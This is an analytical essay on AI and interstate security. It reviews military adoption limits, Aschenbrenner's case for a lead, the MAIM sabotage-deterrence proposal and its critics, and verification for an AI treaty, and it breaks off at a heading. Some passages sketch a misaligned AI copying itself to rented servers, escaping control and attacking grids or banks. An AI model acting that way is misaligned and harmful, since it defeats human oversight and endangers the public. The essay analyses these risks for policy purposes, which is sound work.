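Adoption might stay slow even with superintelligent advice. Fearon argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that a brilliant weapon design still needs factories and people's cooperation. A military then has to turn the new weapon into a usable force, which takes thousands of decisions by people who each know things the others don't.

Fearon thinks some of these limits are as firm as the laws of physics, and he cites Arrow's theorem, a result in economics about collective choice. Suppose the army ranks drones above missiles and missiles above ships. The navy prefers ships, then drones, then missiles, and the air force prefers missiles, then ships, then drones. If they vote on two options at a time, drones beat missiles, missiles beat ships, and ships beat drones, so there is no overall winner. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining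 rankings can always produce a consistent overall ranking while meeting a few modest conditions, one of which is that no single person dictates the result. This limit would apply to a superintelligence too.

However, Arrow's theorem limits how fairly groups can choose more than how quickly. A defense minister can pick drones and order everyone to use them, but they may not obey. In the 1980s, the Pentagon's weapons used 400 programming languages and variants, and the Pentagon tried to make everyone use one, Ada. Ding and Dafoe recount that it called a meeting of contractors to enforce the standard, and the Air Force didn't send anyone. That effectively exempted the Air Force's new fighter, one of the most complex software projects of the time. AI agents could do much of the work of translating the code, but they couldn't have made the Air Force cooperate.

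The obstacle would shrink if AI replaced the people whose cooperation a leader needs, so some of what slows adoption also protects people from their own governments. Fearon cites research by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a head of state or the leader of an AI project might seize power with an AI workforce loyal to one person.

Accidents could cancel out some of the gains from fast adoption. Jackson borrows Ding's distinction between a sprint to build advanced AI and a marathon to put it to use, and adds that the country with the largest benefits after subtracting losses from accidents will win the marathon. To illustrate, suppose two countries each gain 100 a year from advanced AI. One starts at once but loses 40 a year to accidents, while the other starts two years later and loses only 20. After eight years, each has a net total of 480, and the late starter then pulls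 ahead. But the late starter would never catch up if the early starter used its two-year lead to cripple it.

### Where slow adoption stops being reassuring

If absorption takes years, a country that develops AGI won't have a transformed army right away. Its rivals will have time to copy the technology or find ways around it, and less reason to start a preventive war. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, expect AI to sort countries into winners and losers, but perhaps more slowly than some enthusiasts claim.

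Cyberattack is the main exception. A government could use a new AI system to break into a rival's networks with a small team and no new factories, so Horowitz's two obstacles would barely slow it down. Ding's theory explains little about this kind of power. Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his argument was about economic competition and applied less to other ways AI could affect national security.

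AI companies are another exception. They can adopt AI faster than almost any other organization because they have skilled engineers, plentiful data and code they can test automatically. Their systems could become far more capable while hospitals and armies are still deciding whether to use older models. Slow adoption across the economy is therefore weak evidence that the most advanced systems are still easy to control.

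These theories explain how organizations learn to use a tool, and none was meant for an AI system that acts without anyone having adopted it. A misaligned system that had copied itself onto rented servers wouldn't need a procurement budget, a training program or the navy's consent. Some of Fearon's limits would still apply, since it couldn't build a drone swarm without factories and people or robots to run them. Those limits would constrain it less if it attacked a power grid, because damaging a grid takes far less than building one.

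Countries that are good at adopting AI may also be more exposed to loss of control. They will give more AI agents access to banks, power stations and weapons, and an AI that escapes human control could do the most harm where people have already connected it to many critical systems.

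## Strategists' objections to plans for deterring or winning a superintelligence race

If an AI company reaches superintelligence while most armies are still learning to use earlier AI, being first may matter more than adopting AI well. Two well-known plans start from that possibility. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that the United States should reach superintelligence first, with a comfortable lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any country that tries this, and want to turn the threat of sabotage into a system of deterrence. All four writers consider loss of control a real danger and look for a strategy between states that would reduce it.

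### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

Aschenbrenner thought AGI was plausible by 2027. He expected AI systems to take over AI research soon afterwards and make a decade of progress in a year or less, which would produce superintelligence. He argued that within a few years superintelligence could create a gap in military technology like the one in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition in that war was perhaps two or three decades ahead of Iraq, and it used stealth aircraft and precision weapons to destroy a large Iraqi army while losing few of its own soldiers.

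He also had a safety argument for seeking a lead. The most dangerous time would come when AI systems were quickly designing their own successors, and researchers might need to pause to check whether they could still trust the systems. A country could pause for six months and still finish first if it were two years ahead, but not if it were two months ahead. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, too, the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows.

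Aschenbrenner therefore wanted AI companies to protect their secrets from Chinese spies immediately and to build their largest computing clusters in the United States or allied democracies. He expected the US government to be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Under his plan, once it was clear who would win, Washington would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise to leave the country alone if it agreed not to race.

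Security scholars have reasons to doubt several of these steps. Fearon thinks a nuclear-armed rival could still deter a country with AGI. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* rejects the idea of a sprint to a clear finish line and proposes a strategy for spreading AI through the economy. The offer to China also faces a commitment problem, because a rising state's promises are hard to trust. A lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives up some of it to work on safety, and a government that believed it was racing for its survival might prefer to keep all of it.

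Hendrycks and his coauthors dispute a different assumption, that China would not respond to a plan like Aschenbrenner's, which they call a monopoly strategy. They argue that a national superintelligence project would need enormous data centers that satellites could easily spot, and that the more decisive its builders expected superintelligence to be, the more a rival would risk to stop them.

### How MAIM would work

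Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a plan with three parts: keeping dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors, staying competitive with China, and deterring rivals through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

Advocates of deterrence reason that a rival building superintelligence may be able to dominate every other country if it keeps control of its AI, and that everyone may die if it loses control. Other governments therefore have a strong motive to disable the rival's project before it is finished.

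Intelligence agencies would watch for any project that looked like a bid for dominance. The clearest example is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement, each generation building the next. AI that merely helps human researchers wouldn't count. If a government detected such a project, it could respond in stages:

1. Espionage. Spies learn what the rival is building and where it is vulnerable.
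2. Covert sabotage. Hackers or blackmailed employees corrupt the training data or tamper with the model, so that it turns out mediocre and nobody is sure why.
3. Open cyberattack. The attacker shuts down a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. Physical attack. Missiles or saboteurs destroy data centers, though Hendrycks and colleagues doubt this would be necessary.
5. Wider hostilities. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

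Each stage gives the rival a chance to back down before the next. A government that expected this response would have little reason to start a secret sprint, since it would spend billions on a project that the other country would wreck. It might prefer slower development that both countries could observe, with neither getting far ahead.

Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest ways to make the threats less dangerous. Governments could explain in advance which projects they would attack and how. They could avoid burying or fortifying data centers, and build them far from cities so that a strike would kill few people. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add inspections and chips that report their location. They expect MAIM to be needed only for some years, until governments can set up something easier to verify.

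*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the case for MAIM published in TIME for general readers, is more combative. It calls for the United States to warn rivals that it will retaliate against destabilizing projects, and to expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks. A Chinese official who read it might not see MAIM as a plan for mutual restraint.

### Two groups of critics

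Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr published the first detailed objections from professional strategists the same month, in the RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. All three had studied war and deterrence for years before they wrote about AI. Mazarr led the RAND study of what deters attacks on allies, and Mueller wrote a book-length study of preventive attacks with colleagues in 2006.

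Other critics work in AI policy and share most of Hendrycks's expectations about the technology. David Abecassis wrote *Refining MAIM* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI does not object to threats as such; its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposed in 2023 that countries in a moratorium should be willing to bomb a rogue data center. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence stable and find that MAIM clearly lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

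These two groups agree on a great deal, but not independently. Abecassis took his tests for successful deterrence partly from Mazarr's earlier work, and Wildeford and Delaney credit some of their points to the RAND commentary. The groups differ on the technology. Mazarr doubts there will be a sudden leap to superintelligence that is worth sabotaging, whereas Abecassis worries that there will be one and that sabotage won't stop it.

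### Seeing the red line

The RAND commentators argued that there is no obvious point in AI development at which to attack, and that intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. In a passage that Mazarr quotes in his later essay, they wrote that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

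When real attempts are rare, most alarms can be false even if the intelligence agency raising them is right 90 percent of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 percent chance each year that a rival is attempting a recursion. The agency detects 90 percent of real attempts and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. Over a hundred years, it would detect an average of 4.5 real attempts and raise 9.5 false alarms, so about two alarms in three would be false.

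Abecassis adds that a rival could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. AI already speeds up AI research and will speed it up a little more each year, with no single day on which it takes over the work. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often find new abilities after training, so a foreign spy would find it even harder to judge a model's abilities. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar argument in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) and warns that a sudden breakthrough could catch governments off guard.

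Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable red line. In most projections, they say, it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no enemy has tested this by taking down the power grid, even though nobody knows exactly how devastating the attack would have to be. They add that poor intelligence about rivals would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

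Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a red line can be vague, but this objection mostly stands. Everyone would notice if the power grid went dark, so the vagueness there is only about how the United States would respond. With a recursion, it is also unclear whether anything has happened. Agents already write much of the code at leading AI companies, so a foreign agency would have to distinguish a company where a few people supervise thousands of AI systems doing research from one where nobody does. Poor intelligence is a problem for any race, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but a false alarm is more likely to end in an attack if both governments have prepared attacks and promised to use them.

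### Delay or defeat

Mazarr recalls the RAND commentary's point that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The commentators also warned that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack, so the threat of attack could fail when it mattered most.

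Abecassis finds that most ways to sabotage an AI project only slow it down. Developers who notice tampering with a training run can go back to the last good copy of the model. Even the Stuxnet worm probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread among many sites and owners, some of whom would notice an attack and turn off the power. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly, though he admits that the sample is small.

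If each country lost three months of work a year to sabotage, a project that needed three years of uninterrupted work would take four, and the leading country would still be ahead.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is more fragile than this. They point to lax security at most AI companies and to the supply chain for the best chips, which a powerful state could block for months or years. Protecting both would take time and money that a racing country would rather spend on research. They also argue that MAIM could be useful even if it didn't stop superintelligence, provided it slowed a reckless project or pushed developers toward safer methods.

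A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay defends MAIM by arguing that governments fear the gap between their own AI and a rival's, so stealing the rival's model could work as well as sabotaging it. Theft may preserve the balance of power, but if the danger is that a superintelligence will escape human control, theft makes things worse, because two countries would then have a copy. MAIM can only delay that danger, which helps only if someone uses the time to make the systems safer.

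### Carrying out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would dare carry out serious sabotage. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data center would be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Most people also currently see training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data center as an outrage.

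In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Delaney divides the case for MAIM into a chain of claims. He gives the first claim, which depends on Chinese leaders recognizing how much an American superintelligence would threaten them, about a 70 percent chance of being true. If an argument needs three claims, and each has a 70 percent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all three are true is about a third.

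Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, explains that announcing a red line makes a threat more believable but also shows a rival how far it can safely go. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, and over the past decade both American and Russian leaders have declared red lines and then let others cross them. Small, deniable attacks are easier to carry out, but they usually do less damage.

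Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments realize what is at stake. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that intelligence agencies and cyber commands prepare attacks on rivals' technology even when the stakes are low. The RAND commentators had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description applies instead to seeking total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defense.

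Mueller notes that preemptive war may be legal but preventive war usually isn't, which weakens the legal case for attacking a rival's AI project. But governments have broken this rule before, and Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that a frightened government would find a justification. Covert sabotage is the most believable part of MAIM because it is close to what spies already do, while the higher stages of escalation remain doubtful.

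Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM doesn't depend on tracing the sabotage, because it works by breaking the project. Nuclear retaliation, by contrast, requires knowing who attacked. This is a good answer to Wildeford and Delaney, who had listed attribution as one of MAIM's weaknesses. But it is hard to reconcile with another part of the plan, in which early sabotage warns a rival to stop before things get worse. If engineers think a bug ruined their training run, they won't know that another country is warning them.

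### A reason to stop

The RAND commentators object that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as arguing that a country that halts its program loses essentially as much as one whose program is sabotaged. A country might therefore keep going and hope the sabotage fails.

Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a country, and both halting and being sabotaged are worth 0. If sabotage has a 90 percent chance of working, racing is still worth 10 on average, so the country races. It would halt if being sabotaged were instead worth −20, for example because the attack also damaged the rest of its economy, since racing would then be worth 10 minus 18, or −8. It would also halt, without any extra punishment, if halting were worth 15 because the rival halted too and both countries felt safer.

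The first way leads toward wider war. Abecassis thinks MAIM would end in this kind of escalation, because sabotage alone can't guarantee that a project fails and the possible gains are enormous.

The second way requires each government to believe that its restraint will be rewarded. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, says less about this. It mainly suggests that both sides leave their AI projects visible and vulnerable. Mueller finds this hard to imagine in the United States, where data centers are numerous, partly interchangeable and owned by several private companies. It would also reassure China only if Chinese leaders were confident they could do enough damage to matter. Wildeford and Delaney add that Washington may not want to give up a chance of dominance.

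Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country racing at all costs would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, which would slow it down. If it ignored every warning, other countries would at least know it was racing at all costs. They doubt any government would race under those conditions, and they think most would prefer inspections to an all-out race. Abecassis finds this circular, because MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

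The problem isn't completely circular, because spies and satellites could provide enough information to begin with, and governments might then build up inspections step by step. But the RAND objection still stands, because Hendrycks and Khoja show that MAIM could increase the disadvantages of racing, but not that they would outweigh the expected benefits.

MAIM's name also suggests more stability than the plan provides. Mazarr points out that mutual assured destruction rested on both superpowers' ability to retaliate. MAIM instead depends on each side being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and say critics shouldn't judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. That comparison is more accurate but much less reassuring, because the United States used force against Iran's program, while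 the Cold War superpowers never bombed each other.

### What the strategists propose instead

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and work together against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- The United States improves its intelligence on foreign AI programs and on early signs of misuse or loss of control.
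- It keeps investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind.
- It makes its whole society harder to damage, with better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, plans for operating when systems fail, and work on AI alignment and control.

The last part matters most to him because it would help preserve the ability to retaliate, which he considers the true source of nuclear peace during the Cold War. He doesn't expect the promises alone to achieve much because the two governments trust each other too little.

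Mazarr's plan depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields. He expects separate emergencies along the way, some caused by hostile people and others by AI systems acting on their own. The mass break-in by AI agents through print-management software fits this forecast, as does the narrow gap between the leading countries, which Wildeford and Delaney put at about six months in 2025.

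But a small gap in time can become a large gap in ability if progress speeds up. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that speed, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old rate. The main factual disagreement between Mazarr and MAIM's proponents is whether this will happen, and deterrence experts can't settle that from their own field. Mazarr recognizes that leaders might panic if they believed a single great threshold lay ahead, even if he is right that there isn't one.

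Frelinger and Mueller try to depend less on a forecast. The name of their strategy, AGI Rideout, echoes a term from nuclear planning, where forces that can "ride out" an attack spare a president from having to launch missiles at the first warning. They want the United States to make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, even if those weapons change quickly. They also want American leaders to have as many choices as possible once advanced AI exists.

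Among the AI policy critics, Abecassis wants to move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Both are easier to detect than recursive self-improvement, and acting then would give a government more time. But this would mean giving up or delaying many of AI's benefits, and it would require something close to a treaty. Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite approach, in which the United States would hide and harden its AI projects and threaten massive retaliation against any attack on them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

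In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to connect worries about war with worries about AI itself. They argue that humanity needs both a way to live with AI in which people keep real influence over their own lives and enough stability between rival powers to build it, and that each depends on the other. Edward Geist, a co-author, doubts that AI could make a disarming nuclear strike possible, so interest in human control is not limited to people who expect superintelligence to overturn deterrence.

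Resilience and promises of restraint are safer than MAIM if the main danger is a war started by mistake, but less adequate if another country is about to lose control of a superintelligence. Mazarr's plan might give the United States warning and help it cope with some of the damage, but the United States would have promised not to attack the other country's project. MAIM at least includes a way to try to stop the project, though perhaps only for a few months. A strategist who rejects sabotage and doubts that a treaty could work would have to rely on persuading the other government to stop.

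## Why arms control scholars doubt an AI treaty

If threats of sabotage like those in MAIM are too dangerous, rival governments could try to agree on limits on AI instead. Several groups have drafted plans for such a treaty. Many arms control scholars expect these plans to fail, mainly because they doubt that rivals could check one another's compliance without giving away secrets they value more than the treaty.

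### What the treaties would do

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal, a ban under which every member country would stop anyone on its territory from building superintelligence and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders who try. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, points out that Susan Rice, Steve Bannon and Admiral Mike Mullen all called for a prohibition in 2025, so support isn't confined to one party.

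A narrower treaty would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, because the size of a training run roughly indicates how capable and risky the model will be. Scher and Thiergart (2024) use such a cap as a substitute in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They would prefer to require developers to show that a system is safe before building it, but they think the science of AI safety is too immature for anyone to write that rule yet.

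Other plans borrow from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes proposals for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, and for a joint research project like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Under the "Chips for Peace" proposal, members would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI and withhold chips from nonmembers. Some scholars have revived a 1940s idea for an international body that would itself control all the most dangerous work.

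### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree to spend less on arms, even though arming often leaves both sides about where they started, but poorer. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they like. The problem is that inspectors with that much access would also see things unrelated to compliance.

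In their model, one state might arm secretly and the other might monitor it. A deal can work only if monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to use what it learns to attack or build up its own forces.

As a made-up example, suppose a secret program costs a state 2 and has a 20 percent chance of success in a given year, and success would leave the state 70 better off than if the deal collapsed. Before counting any lost reward for complying, cheating is worth 20 percent of 70, minus 2, or 12. The state gets 20 for complying with the deal, but loses this reward if inspectors catch it or if the program succeeds and the new weapons become known. If inspectors have a 50 percent chance of catching a program that hasn't yet succeeded, the state loses the reward 60 percent of the time (20 percent from success plus half of the remaining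 80 percent), for an expected loss of 12. This equals the gain from cheating, so any lower chance of detection would make cheating worthwhile.

Suppose the monitoring state gets 50 from the deal and could get 30 by attacking without any help from inspections. If every ten percentage points of detection add 2.5 to the value of an attack, the monitoring state will keep its word as long as detection is no higher than 80 percent, so a deal can work between 50 and 80 percent. If every ten points add 5, the maximum falls to 40 percent, which is below the 50 percent minimum, and no deal is possible.

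The range also shrinks if cheating gets faster. If the secret program had a 30 percent chance of success instead of 20, inspectors would need about a 93 percent chance of catching it. This is a problem for an AI treaty, because a few months of work can make a large difference in AI.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Checking armies and air forces would have required inspectors, and the British feared that inspectors would see how weak their forces were (the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty put it).

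Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programs also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington could have helped Saddam's enemies overthrow him. American officials assumed he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

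The United States and the Soviet Union did manage to agree on inspections in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Washington had first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized it couldn't accept them at its own sites. The final treaty provided for a sensor at a Soviet factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe another device used under the same treaty. It measured neutrons so that inspectors could distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a legal one that looked identical from the outside.

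These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman have to judge the risks of inspection largely from what officials said about them, and officials can exaggerate. By the late 1980s, for example, Soviet leaders had concluded that their military opposed inspections mostly to hide its bureaucratic excess and incompetence. Governments may be able to safely allow more openness than their security services admit.

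### The dead zone

Jervis asked whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, ask whether observers can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. If they can't, inspectors need to see more before they can be sure nobody is cheating, which raises the minimum access required in the numerical example. Their second variable is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. The more places it appears, the more unrelated secrets an inspector will come across, which lowers the maximum access a state will allow.

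| | Technology with few uses | Technology used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since the 1970s | Possible if spies can do the checking or inspectors see little: warships |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear material | The "dead zone": cyber weapons, satellites and AI |

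Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because it has the worst value on both variables. With small changes, software that guides a fleet of crop-monitoring drones could guide a swarm over a battlefield. To determine the software's purpose, an inspector might need to see the algorithms, the training data and the plans for using them, and would learn a great deal about the country's companies and weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed for the same reason. States let inspectors into nuclear power plants partly because the inspectors learn almost nothing there about the country's tanks and aircraft.

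A technology's military and civilian uses can become easier to tell apart over time. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had moved the missiles into underground silos but still kept space rockets on open launch pads, so anyone with a satellite could tell them apart. The superpowers didn't do this for arms control, but it helped. Vaynman and Volpe want governments to deliberately make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI.

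Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of the leading states and companies. Members would require military AI to carry a digital watermark, run on separate chips or networks, and explain its decisions in terms people can follow. Countries that wanted advanced military AI from a member would have to adopt the same standards. They expect companies to join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms had a similar incentive with the Chemical Weapons Convention, since they faced losses of up to $600 million a year if they were left outside it.

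The cartel might make an arms race less secretive, but it would do little about superintelligence. Its rules apply to weapons, and Vaynman and Volpe would let civilian AI remain a "black box". But private companies are building the most capable systems for civilian customers, so a company could lose control of one without breaking the rules. Vaynman and Volpe also say that the cartel can work only if getting AGI first doesn't give one country the means to eliminate its rivals. Most people who want a ban on superintelligence expect that it would give a country those means.

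### Counting chips instead of reading code

A ban on superintelligence avoids part of the dead-zone problem, because inspectors don't have to tell military from civilian uses if both are illegal. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the interwar powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and spies might then have been able to check compliance. Giving up superintelligence would be less disruptive than giving up cars and trucks in one sense, since no economy depends on it yet, but governments that expect enormous wealth from it may disagree.

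Inspectors would still have to tell forbidden training from permitted AI work. The technical researchers are more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe that this can be done. Large training runs need huge numbers of specialized chips. Miotti notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than rely on satellites to spot large data centers, because a cheater could spread its training across many small sites. Inspectors would count the chips in each data center, install cameras and then check the owner's records of how the chips were used. A site with 10,000 chips, for example, can do 7.2 million chip-hours of work in a 30-day month. If the owner can show that 7 million of those hours went to permitted jobs, only 200,000 are left, perhaps too few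 for an illegal training run. Inspectors could test the records by rerunning some of the jobs in a data center that both sides trust. Without reading the owner's code, they could also divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and limit the connections between groups to speeds that are fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for training.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to catch a violation:

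- security features inside the chips that record what they do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying

The devices would compare what the chips did with what the owner declared, ideally without exposing the model, data or code. They would be AI's version of the neutron detector. In the numerical example, they would raise the ceiling because inspectors could detect more cheating without learning more secrets.

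Rivals would also have to trust the devices. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each build a security processor for the same AI chip, which would lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors could also take apart one in every thousand finished devices. They would then have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one tampered device if someone had tampered with 1,000, and a chance of over 99 percent if someone had tampered with 5,000. But a thief trying to smuggle out a trained AI model might need to tamper with only one device, which inspectors would have a one in a thousand chance of catching.

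Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the chip features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblowing and interviews could start almost immediately, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its accomplices carefully. Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they review need years of development. They also worry that better algorithms will let developers do more with fewer chips, which would make any fixed cap too loose.

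They suggest that physical access can often replace missing technology, so a treaty would be feasible even if governments needed it very soon. That may be true, but Coe and Vaynman found that governments refuse such access. The technical reply is therefore stronger for a treaty some years away, when the devices might be ready, than for one signed now. Waiting is also risky, because Miotti expects that superintelligence may eventually need so little hardware that monitoring becomes impossible.

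Even perfect verification would show only that a developer had followed the rule. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can confirm, and that no comparable test can show whether an AI system will cause harm.

### How useful is the nuclear analogy?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an IAEA for AI also stress the idea's limits. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead the field, and nothing has yet persuaded governments of AI's dangers as Hiroshima did with nuclear weapons. Chips are also an imperfect parallel to uranium. They are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and once someone releases a trained model, others can copy it without repeating the training, which isn't possible with a bomb.

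Hatz argues that the analogy is still valuable because it gives scholars a language for discussing strategy and warnings from plans that failed, and makes radical proposals easier to take seriously. Her sample probably leans toward people who find the comparison useful, since she included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. But the Baruch Plan supports her point about failure. The United States presented the plan to the United Nations in 1946, and it would have put all dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one study in the review concludes that Moscow saw it as a way to lock in American dominance. Beijing could see a treaty that relied on Western control of the chip supply in much the same way.

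The nuclear record also supports a ban less than Miotti suggests when he notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence may explain that just as well as treaties do, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to stop everyone from having it. Coe and Vaynman explain that a total ban is hard because one hidden bomb matters far more when nobody else has any than when each side may keep a hundred.

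### If both sides fear losing control

Arms control theory usually assumes that a successful cheater gains an advantage. Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building superintelligence, because nobody could control it. If governments believed this, they would have much less reason to cheat.

In the earlier example, success was worth 70 to the cheater. Suppose its leaders see a one in four chance that the system would escape their control and leave them with a loss of 70 instead. Success is then worth only 35 on average, and inspectors need about a 6 percent chance of catching the program, down from 50. Ordinary spying might be enough, as it was for battleships. Fear of losing control also makes the deal more valuable, because if it collapses, the rival will start building again and might lose control too. If that raised the reward for complying from 20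 to 30, the required chance of detection would fall from 50 to 25 percent, even if the cheater trusted its own engineers completely.

The risk of losing control could therefore make an AI treaty easier to reach than Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone implies. But monitoring has to deter the government that is least afraid of losing control. If the reward is still 20 and that government's leaders put the chance of losing control at 5 percent, inspectors need about a 41 percent chance of catching them. Leaders may well accept that superintelligence is dangerous in general and still trust their own scientists to manage it. Progress in safety research could even weaken the treaty, since a government that thought it had learned to control superintelligence would be more tempted to build it.

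Governments that fear advanced AI might also disagree widely about where to draw the line, even if each wants AI to be as capable as possible without being dangerous. It is also not enough for each to want the other to stop. Baker and colleagues note that an uncontrolled system built elsewhere could still harm a country that held back alone.

Baker and colleagues think a terrorist attack using AI, or a near miss, could change minds quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. A treaty might then be politically possible for a few months. The verification devices would take years to build, so someone would have to start before most governments were convinced they needed them.

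## Why the field puts misuse and interstate war first

Governments will pay for verification devices early only if someone persuades them that losing control of AI is a serious danger. Security scholars are among the people governments would ask, and most of them worry more about wars between states and people misusing AI than about loss of control. Funding may influence this ranking, but much of it follows from how the field decides what counts as a threat.

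### Capability and intent

Analysts usually consider an adversary a threat only if it has both the ability and the intent to do harm. Britain's submarines could destroy dozens of American cities, but the United States doesn't prepare for a British attack. North Korea's arsenal is smaller, yet it causes constant alarm.

Scholars usually treat AI as a capability and look for a person or government to supply the intent. In this tool framing, AI is an instrument whose effects depend on who uses it. For example, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon asks what AGI would allow "its master" to do to a nuclear rival.

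State-centrism, which treats states as the most important actors in world politics, leads scholars to look for intent only in foreign governments. It also affects the field's vocabulary. The editors of the same volume explain that "stability" and "instability" in its papers generally refer to conflict between states, though they allow that AGI might also upset economies and institutions. Under that definition, an AI system taking control of the banks would not count as instability unless it led to conflict between states.

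### One blackout, two causes

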